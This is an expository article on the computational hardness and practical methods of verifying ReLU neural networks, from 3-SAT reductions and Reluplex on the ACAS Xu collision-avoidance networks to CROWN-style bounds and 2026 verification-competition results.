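Verification stays hard even for networks with a simple structure. The network above has only one hidden layer and one output, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still hard when each ReLU has only a single input. Each clause's requirement, such as a + b + c ≥ 1, is a linear inequality, so one can move it into the specification and drop the clause ReLUs. Only the ReLUs that exclude fractions remain, and each takes one variable as input. Without them, the puzzle would be a linear program, so all the difficulty comes from forcing each input to take one of two values.

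Verification remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the positive and negative numbers.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. If P and NP differ, any method that always computes an upper bound in polynomial time will, for some networks, return a bound more than a thousand times the true maximum.

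### Few inputs

The 3-SAT network needs one input for each variable, so it says little about networks like ACAS Xu, which always have five. With so few inputs, listing the regions that actually occur may be affordable. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this layer by layer and then solves linear programs on each region. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the running time is roughly

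n^(h × d) × (a polynomial in the size of the problem)

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is polynomial in n, but the exponent can be large. With five inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the first factor by 2^5 = 32. With six hidden layers, as in ACAS Xu, doubling the width multiplies that factor by 2^30, or about a billion.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. A running time of 2^d × n³, for example, would be practical for five inputs and wide networks. Froese and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is that solving 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v in the worst case, which rules out even 2^√v. If it holds, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is essentially the best one can do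 in the worst case. Whether the exponent can still shrink by a constant factor is an open question.

The proof uses a puzzle about a graph, which is a set of points with lines connecting some of them. Each point has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one point of each colour so that a line connects every pair of chosen points. The network has one input per colour, whose value encodes the chosen point of that colour. The codes are whole numbers picked so that no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of points, and a few ReLUs can test whether a line connects them. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that. A puzzle with thousands of points but only five colours becomes a wide network with five inputs.

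Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. In their proof, the first layers break the input into digits, each digit determines which variable is set to true, and the remaining layers check the formula.

### Narrow networks

That single-input network is deep, and its layers are also wide. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether a single-input network has a counterexample between 0 and 1 is NP-complete even with four neurons per layer. The network's depth grows with the size of the puzzle.

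A whole assignment can be packed into one number by writing it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. True, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. In the base-4 encoding, numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the network's output can change continuously from one digit's value to the other's across the gap between ½ and ¾.

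As with 3-SAT, the network must also exclude inputs that do not encode any assignment. Bournez and colleagues do this by repeating a block two neurons wide once for each variable. The final result is zero only when the input is very close to one of the 2^n valid codes. These codes resemble the Cantor set, a fractal made by removing the middle of an interval, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on.

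Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify because their output only rises or only falls and has few straight pieces. Nobody knows whether verification is hard at width 2 or 3. If the specification allows only valid codes as inputs, verification is NP-complete at width 3, and only width 2 remains open. The tent network has width 2, so a network can have exponentially many regions at a width where nobody has proved that verification is hard.

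### Other kinds of network

Quantized networks, which store their weights and values as low-precision whole numbers, are no easier to verify in the worst case. If inputs must be whole numbers, requiring them to lie between 0 and 1 leaves only 0 and 1, so the clause ReLUs need nothing else to enforce those values. Verification can be harder with activation functions other than ReLU. Bournez and colleagues cite proofs that for some functions built from polynomials, and for some smooth ones, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers generally believe that this problem is harder than any in NP. One reason is that fixing a pattern no longer leaves a linear program, and even x² = 2 has no solution that one can write out in full as a decimal.

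### The puzzles as a benchmark

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition turns the reduction into a practical test. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 random 3-SAT puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and converted each into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, as above, but uses a separate output to exclude fractions. Tools had about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

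| Tool | Counterexamples found (of 50) | Properties proved (of 50) | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 each | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

ACT, NNV and n2v found every counterexample but proved almost nothing. This fits the difference between the two tasks, since one solution is enough to settle a solvable puzzle, while proving that a puzzle has no solution requires covering every case. NNV, for instance, begins by running the network on a set of sample inputs, any of which might happen to be a solution. Random puzzles with few clauses per variable tend to have many solutions, which makes it more likely that a sample will be one.

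The top four tools show that a better search makes the same instances manageable. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, so no tool could have tried them one by one in 100 seconds. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from SAT solvers, which learn a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it, but the other three tools reached the same score with different methods. These puzzles are small by the standards of SAT research, and a dedicated solver would normally finish one with 100 variables in well under a second. A perfect score on the benchmark therefore does not mean that a tool can cope with hard 3-SAT puzzles in general.

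### What this means for a particular network

NP-completeness describes how the running time grows in the worst case over all networks and specifications, so a particular instance may still be easy. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, SAT solvers handle many puzzles from hardware design with millions of variables by exploiting the puzzles' structure. Katz and colleagues expected something similar for networks. In their experiments on ACAS Xu, the search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

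The networks in these proofs are deliberately built to encode logic puzzles, so they may be a poor guide to trained networks. But nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to verify. Froese and colleagues write that guaranteeing a small number of regions would require very specific assumptions, and that it is unclear which assumptions would be natural or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest training networks to be easy to verify, or choosing special architectures.

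## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: searching the patterns exactly

Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in the same paper that showed verification to be NP-complete. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle. Their method, Reluplex, gives exact answers but usually examines only a tiny share of the activation patterns. Some of the proofs took hours or days, while several tools in the 2026 competition needed less than two minutes for each.

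### The networks and two of their specifications

ACAS Xu bases its advice on seven quantities, including the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory. The developers first trained a single network and later replaced it with 45, which made lookups faster. Each network covers one of nine times (from 0 to 100 seconds) and one of five previous advisories, and takes the other five quantities as inputs. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, compared with more than 2 GB for the lookup table.

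The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. Under Property 3, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. At the speeds the property allows, the two aircraft would close that distance in under a second. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three are for cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

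Property 7 applies to only one network, which handles the case where vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. This network must never advise a strong turn. The property allows every angle and heading, distances of up to 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) and almost any speed, so its input set is far larger than that of property 3.

A counterexample to property 3 is an allowed input for which none of the other four advisories scores lower than "clear of conflict". This condition is four linear inequalities, so once the states of all 300 neurons are fixed, a single linear program can determine whether a counterexample with those states exists.

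### Postponing the on/off choices

The simplex method keeps a trial value for every variable in a linear program and corrects the values that break a constraint, one at a time. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends this method to neural networks. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to break the ReLU relation. It then repairs the mismatch by changing one of the two values.

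The toy network from the first section shows how this works. It has z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. To look for a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and could proceed like this:

1. y has to reach at least 1.5, so the first ReLU's output goes up to 1.5.
2. That ReLU's input, z1, is still 0, so it goes up to 1.5 as well.
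3. Neither x1 nor x2 may exceed 1, so x1 becomes 1 and x2 becomes 0.5.
4. This makes z2 equal to 0.5, while the second ReLU's output is still 0. Raising that output to 0.5 lifts y to 2.

All the values are now consistent, and (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. Finding it required no guesses about whether a neuron was on or off.

Repairs can also keep undoing each other, so after five repairs to the same ReLU, Katz and colleagues' implementation splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. This guarantees that the search ends, because in the worst case it splits on every neuron and solves a linear program for each pattern.

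Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, all with solutions, about two of the networks. Reluplex solved each in under 100 seconds. With a four-hour limit, the optimisation solver Gurobi solved three. Two of the four logic solvers solved two problems each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting a problem into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not.

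### Closing branches early

To prove a property, the search has to rule out every pattern, and bounds on the neurons' values make this feasible.

Interval bounds are the simplest kind. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight takes its highest value and every input with a negative weight takes its lowest. In the toy network, x1 − x2 can be at most 1 − (−1) = 2. The ranges of one layer's outputs give the ranges for the next, so one pass through the network yields bounds for every neuron. Each split narrows some of the ranges, which can settle undecided neurons. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled all the others.

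The size of the input set greatly affects how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues also checked the local robustness of one network around five inputs. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds with epsilon at 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1.

Bounds can also settle the specification itself before all the neurons are fixed. Here is how a proof of y ≤ 2.5 goes for the toy network:

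| Neurons fixed so far | Upper bound on y | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 + 2 = 4 | split on z1 |
| z1 off | 0 + 2 = 2 | proved |
| z1 on | 2 + 2 = 4 | split on z2 |
| z1 on, z2 off | 2 + 0 = 2 | proved |
| z1 on, z2 on | 2 (from a linear program) | proved |

With z1 off, the bound is already low enough whatever the state of z2, so three cases suffice instead of four. This method is called branch and bound, and it saves more work as the number of neurons grows. In a network with 300 undecided neurons, closing a branch after 20 splits settles 2^280 patterns at once.

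On property 3, Reluplex needed an average of about 1,240 splits per network. Its longest chains of nested splits averaged 22 splits, and a full tree of that depth would contain about four million.

Reluplex also traces contradictions back to the splits that caused them. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then finds that some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the first five splits alone, Reluplex can undo the last three together, without trying their other halves.

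### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also split the input set instead of the neurons. For the toy network, it can cut the range of x2 into four equal parts. When x2 is between 0.5 and 1, z1 is at most 2 and z2 is at most 0.5, so y ≤ 2.5. The interval bounds for each of the other three parts also give y ≤ 2.5, which completes the proof without linear programming.

Fixing a neuron adds a slanted constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, which interval bounds can use only in part. Halving an input's range leaves a smaller box, to which the same quick calculation applies, and can tighten the bounds of every neuron in the network. But splitting the input may never finish. The toy network's true maximum is 2, and on any box that reaches x1 = 1, the interval bound is 2 plus the box's width in the x2 direction. Interval bounds alone therefore never prove y ≤ 2, however finely the input is split.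 Splitting on neurons proves it with the same three cases as in the table.

Splitting the input works well for ACAS Xu because, with only five inputs, the number of boxes stays manageable. On images, the number of boxes grows too fast, and halving the range of one pixel achieves little because a first-layer neuron typically depends on hundreds of pixels.

According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate used the simplest version, basic interval bounds with input splitting, in the 2026 competition and proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. CORA, which splits inputs and neurons at the same time, proved 137.

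### Choosing splits and remembering dead ends

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the tree. Suppose the toy network had a third neuron, ReLU(x2), and a tenth of its output were added to y. Splitting on this neuron first would leave z1 and z2 undecided in both halves, so each half would need three cases, six in total. Splitting on z1 and then z2 would still take only three cases, because the third neuron can add at most 0.1 to y. A useless split at the top of the tree doubles the work below it, and ten such splits multiply it by about a thousand.

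Verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split. Polarity gives priority to neurons whose bounds are evenly balanced around zero, while BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose, penalizing it for bad choices. The penalty for a split is the number of further splits made below it, divided by the number in a full tree. Training from scratch brought no gain, so they had the program imitate the existing rules first. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the problems.

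They tested the learned rule in Marabou, a verifier built on Reluplex, using properties 1 to 4 on the ACAS Xu networks. It took an average of 693 seconds per problem, compared with 771 for Polarity, the best of the three existing rules they tried, and 1,347 for the worst. On local robustness problems for one of the networks, it took 5.88% less time than the best rule and 56.20% less than the worst. It also solved more problems than any of the others within the one-hour limit. However, in both tests the solver went through its main loop slightly more often on average with the learned rule than with Polarity.

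A verifier can also save work by recording combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out. If it finds that no counterexample has neuron 5 on and neuron 12 off, it can record this as a conflict. Whenever it later fixes neuron 5 as on, it can then fix neuron 12 as on without searching the other case.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse such conflicts from one problem in the next. This is sound if the new problem has the same network and output condition and its input set lies inside the old one, because a combination that allows no counterexample in a set allows none in any subset. The reverse does not hold, so a verifier that searches for the largest safe epsilon may reuse conflicts from larger values but not from smaller ones. When it splits an input box, it can reuse all the conflicts found for the whole box in both halves.

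In Marabou, this made the search for the largest safe epsilon on MNIST digits 1.35 times faster on average, and the verifier finished 185 of 1,000 digits instead of 160. On a spacecraft-docking task with four inputs, where the verifier split the input box, it was 1.92 times faster, averaging 43.9 seconds instead of 84.1. The docking averages exclude 189 problems that needed no splitting and so could not benefit.

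Neither experiment used the ACAS Xu networks, but an earlier one did, in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022). The method first merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, so a proof that the smaller network's output stays below a limit also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method undoes some of the merging and tries again. The paper's contribution was to keep a record of the dead ends found in earlier attempts. On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems, this reduced the number of search states by 21.5% and timeouts from 125 to 102. The record-keeping took nearly 10% of the running time, and the new version was slower on 119 problems.

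### From days to two minutes

The results that Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 varied widely from one property to the next:

| Property | What the network must do | Networks | Result in 2017 | Average time when solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Keep the "clear of conflict" score below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 2.7 hours |
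| 3 | Not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is just ahead and approaching | 42 | all proved | 11 minutes |
| 6 | Advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Never advise a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8 | Advise "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

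The competition uses the same ten properties. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. These tools solved property 6 at least 1,500 times faster than Reluplex did. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

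Some of the gain comes from hardware. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, which can work on many sub-problems at once. Parallel computing had already helped in 2017, when Katz, Barrett and colleagues spread one robustness check over five machines and cut its running time from 10.6 hours to 2.5 (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*). The competition tool nnenum used 64 ordinary processor cores instead of a graphics processor and still proved all 139 properties that hold, though it found only 44 of the 47 counterexamples.

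Better bounds also help. The tool SuperSimple looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds once, without splitting, using tighter relaxations than intervals. It proved 54 of the 139 properties this way, so more than a third need no search through the patterns.

The gains from learned splitting and reused conflicts are small by comparison. Even with its learned rule, Swisa and Katz's version of Marabou left 23 of 170 ACAS Xu problems unsolved after an hour each. It ran on a single processor with 2 GB of memory, so the comparison with the competition tools is not fair. Still, a better order of splits does not seem to be the main reason for the progress since 2017.

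### What the proofs leave open

A proof of property 3 covers one decision by one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, how the aircraft respond, and how the system switches between the 45 networks as the situation changes. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advisories prevents collisions. They suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis that looked for safe regions in a lookup-table version of the system.

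The specifications can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, showed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and retraining was planned to correct it.

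The competition results do not amount to 139 checked proofs either. SobolBox tests many inputs, searches around the most promising ones and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. It still received credit for 115 proved properties on ACAS Xu, with no penalties, but it gave two wrong answers on the image-generator benchmark. Agreement between several tools that use sound methods is better evidence for the ACAS Xu results, although rounding errors can affect those tools too. Reluplex, for example, used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, which made mistakes less likely but still possible.

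Some useful properties are much harder to verify than the ten in the benchmark. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two nearby inputs get similar scores. To check this, a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network, which for ACAS Xu means 600 ReLUs. It also has to cover a large set of inputs, so the bounds show fewer of the ReLUs to be always active or always inactive. In 2017, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

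The ACAS Xu networks are easy to verify partly because of how they are written down. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark made with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that the bounds no longer settle the state of some neurons. The rewritten network computes exactly the same function, but proving the same property is harder. The benchmark's developers included ACAS Xu among the networks they rewrote because many established benchmarks had become too easy to show differences between modern verifiers, and they tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions.

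## Image classifiers: bounding many patterns at once

Splitting the input set works for ACAS Xu but is impractical for an image classifier because it has thousands of inputs. Verifiers for such networks compute bounds that cover a huge number of activation patterns at once, and split on single neurons only where those bounds are too loose.

Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks that are good test cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two networks that sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. Each takes 3,072 input values, and they have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The TinyImageNet benchmark has one network, which takes 9,408 input values, has 3.6 million parameters and chooses among 200 classes. All three are residual networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and two ordinary layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights at every position in the image,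 and a residual network adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output. Both operations are affine, so the difficulty still comes from the ReLUs.

A local robustness proof for a CIFAR-100 network needs 99 lower bounds, one on the right class's lead over each of the other classes.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose that a neuron's z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, and write a for the neuron's output, ReLU(z). On a graph of a against z, the ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides are

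a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). All three conditions are linear, so a linear program can include them without fixing whether the neuron is on or off.

In the toy network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Interval bounds gave a looser bound of 4 because they treat z1 and z2 as unrelated, whereas here x2 cancels out. The bound of 3 is still above the true maximum of 2. At (1, 0), for example, both neurons output 1, but the triangles allow up to 1.5 each.

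A triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is zero but the triangle allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l). Tightening the bounds from ±2 to ±1 halves this height from 1 to ½. Errors also build up with depth, because loose bounds in one layer lead to larger triangles in the next.

### Working backwards from the output

Solving linear programs with all the triangles would be too slow for a large network. Each triangle requires a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its neuron's input, and finding the best bounds takes two linear programs per neuron. A network with 50,000 ReLUs would need 100,000 linear programs before the verifier could start checking the specification.

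CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the linear programs with a calculation that runs backwards through the network. The abstract domain of Singh and colleagues uses essentially the same idea. CROWN encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle, and the lower line is a = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

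To find an upper bound, the method writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. It replaces each ReLU output with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's z values, which are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so the step can be repeated until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of that final sum over the input box is as easy to compute as an interval bound. The calculation of y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 above is such a backward pass through one layer. A pass is mostly multiplication of tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very quickly.

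The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the specification that the toy network's y is never less than x1. If both neurons have the same α, the lower lines give y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1, and so

y − x1 ≥ (2α − 1)·x1

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as low as −1, and the proof fails. With α = ½, it is always zero, which proves the property. The extension α-CROWN treats every α in the network as an adjustable number and improves them step by step, much as training improves weights. Any values between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so stopping early only makes the bound looser.

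CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are convex shapes with parallel opposite sides. The usual zonotope for an undecided ReLU has parallel upper and lower lines, which is equivalent to fixing α at u/(u − l), or ½ in the toy network.

### The single-neuron barrier

No choice of α can bring the toy network's upper bound below 3. The triangle is the smallest convex set around one ReLU, so any method that encloses neurons one at a time in convex sets must allow both outputs to be 1.5 at (1, 0).

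Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit, which they called a convex relaxation barrier, matters in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle linear programs exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The solutions did little to close the gap between the faster bounds and the best attacks, so better algorithms for the same relaxation would not have helped much.

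Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks that exploit this weakness. In one design, two neurons receive s + b and s + c, where b is larger than c, so the first output is never lower than the second. With b = 1, c = −1 and s between −2 and 2, separate triangles allow the first output to be 0 and the second to be 0.25 at s = −1. The lower bound on the first output minus the second is therefore −0.25, although the true difference is never negative. None of the five verifiers tested proved more than 36 of the 46 networks of this type within ten minutes each. In another design, either neuron of a pair can be off, but not both at once. PyRAT proved all 14 of these networks, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

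One way past the barrier is to bound several neurons together. In the toy network, y is a convex function of the inputs, and so is y − x1. A convex function on a square is largest at a corner, and y − x1 equals 1 at all four corners. Hence

y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2

which is the true maximum. The difficulty is choosing which neurons to combine. A thousand undecided neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so a verifier can use only a small selection. In a large network, constraints on small groups usually reduce the error without removing it.

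### An exact version with whole numbers

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake encoded the verification problem exactly, as a mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron gets a variable δ that must be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, along with four constraints:

a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u·δ
a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If δ is 0, the first and third force a to be zero, and the second requires z to be at most zero. A neuron needs no δ if the bounds already determine its state.

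A general-purpose solver handles this by branch and bound. It first allows each δ to be a fraction, solves the resulting linear program, and then splits on a δ that should be 0 or 1. Allowing fractions brings back the triangle. Multiplying the third constraint by −l and the fourth by u, and then adding them, removes δ and leaves

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the toy network, the solver therefore first returns 3 again, with both δ's at ¾. Splitting eventually gives the exact maximum of 2, but solving linear programs at every step is slow on large networks. α,β-CROWN uses the encoding only for smaller networks, after running α-CROWN to get tight values for l and u.

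Cutting planes can reduce the amount of splitting. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for every genuine solution but rules out some of the fractional ones. The constraint y ≤ 1 + x1 is an example, since it removes the false solution with y = 3. The search itself can supply others. A recorded conflict, such as the earlier example that no counterexample has neuron 5 on and neuron 12 off, becomes the inequality

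δ5 + (1 − δ12) ≤ 1

A solver that just records the conflict can use it only after fixing one of the two neurons. The inequality helps even while both are undecided, because it excludes combinations such as δ5 = 0.8 with δ12 = 0.3. α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use such inequalities. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to the backward calculation, and BICCOS derives new ones from branches that the search has closed.

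### Making use of each split

When the search fixes a neuron as on or off, an exact line replaces the triangle. The split also restricts the inputs, but a plain backward pass doesn't use this restriction because it ends by maximising over the whole input box.

Consider the branch in which both of the toy network's neurons are off. Its inputs form the left-hand triangle of the square, so x1 cannot be positive, yet the box alone gives only x1 ≤ 1. The method called β-CROWN brings the split conditions into the calculation. In this branch, z1 and z2 are at most zero, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of each can only raise the total:

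x1 ≤ x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2

When β1 and β2 are both ½, the right-hand side is zero, which is the best possible bound. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust all the α's and β's together without solving a linear program. It can also do this for many branches at once on a graphics processor.

The α,β-CROWN team added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of the input set where a bound already proves the specification. For example, suppose the specification for the toy network is y ≤ 2.5. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 proves it wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. For those, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the triangles are smaller. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the proof is complete without any splits. With interval bounds, the same proof took three cases. The developers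 report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that the step cut total running time by more than half on one type of problem, in which the verifier must prove that a neural network controller keeps a system stable.

### Results on the two image benchmarks

Each benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each. The main results in 2026 were:

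| Tool | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: counterexamples | TinyImageNet: proved | TinyImageNet: counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet ones, counting both proofs and counterexamples. If the tools found every counterexample that exists, 167 of the CIFAR-100 properties hold and α,β-CROWN proved 76% of them. NNV's figures need some caution, since its developers also include a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Some of its "proved" answers may therefore not be proofs in the strict sense.

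These percentages do not describe typical images. The α,β-CROWN team, which created both benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and kept only a small proportion with known counterexamples, which makes the remaining instances unusually hard. However, the developers had trained the networks using CROWN, which tends to make them easier to verify.

SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, found almost as many counterexamples as the leading tools but proved no properties, which shows the importance of splitting. The filtering guaranteed that plain CROWN would fail, but it is surprising that α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes, also proved none. Speed may partly explain this, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that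 the best tools proved, so simple bounds are enough for some networks of this size.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second overall, scoring 2,278.6 points in the main track, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It solved one more TinyImageNet instance than α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck over two months, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

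It combines several established techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN. The developers call only one component "maybe new", a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. The result shows that two specialists with an AI agent could quickly match most of the performance of a tool that a larger team had developed over several years. It gives little evidence of what a newcomer to the field could do, because Bak had worked for years on nnenum, which came eleventh.

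The competition recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck. This is encouraging for code that an AI agent mostly wrote, but false proofs could have gone undetected.

### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

The tools in the main track, excluding the early prototype Agate, gave about 24,300 definite answers and received 180 penalties, a rate of about 0.7%. The published count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so it does not show how many proofs were false. Most of the penalties went to two tools on the sentence classifier benchmark, where NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 and nnenum received 54 of its 58.

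The true error rate could be higher, because many benchmarks offer little chance of catching a false proof. On a benchmark of small image transformers, ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers as a result. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition barely checked them.

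SoundnessBench addresses this problem by including counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation. A sound verifier that misses one should time out or return "unknown", but a faulty one may report a proof. The 2026 version has 60 instances, some with these hidden counterexamples, on two networks with about 12,000 inputs.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
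| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

CORA found none of the counterexamples, but it correctly claimed no proofs for those instances. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark too, so α,β-CROWN's high number of counterexamples is weaker evidence than a similar result on an independent benchmark would be. Its only penalty in the main track was on this benchmark.

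Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built 225 instances in which the network is robust. Several verifiers still reported counterexamples, many of them because of numerical tolerances. For one group of networks, Troxell and colleagues used a mixed-integer program to find the exact epsilon at which robustness fails. When they set epsilon to 99.9% of that value, several verifiers wrongly reported a violation. A separate test, with epsilon slightly too large for robustness to hold, revealed a bug that made a popular verifier report false proofs. The bug occurred when a specification listed several alternative ways for the output to be wrong, as local robustness specifications do. The developers have since fixed it.

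### Rounding and checkable proofs

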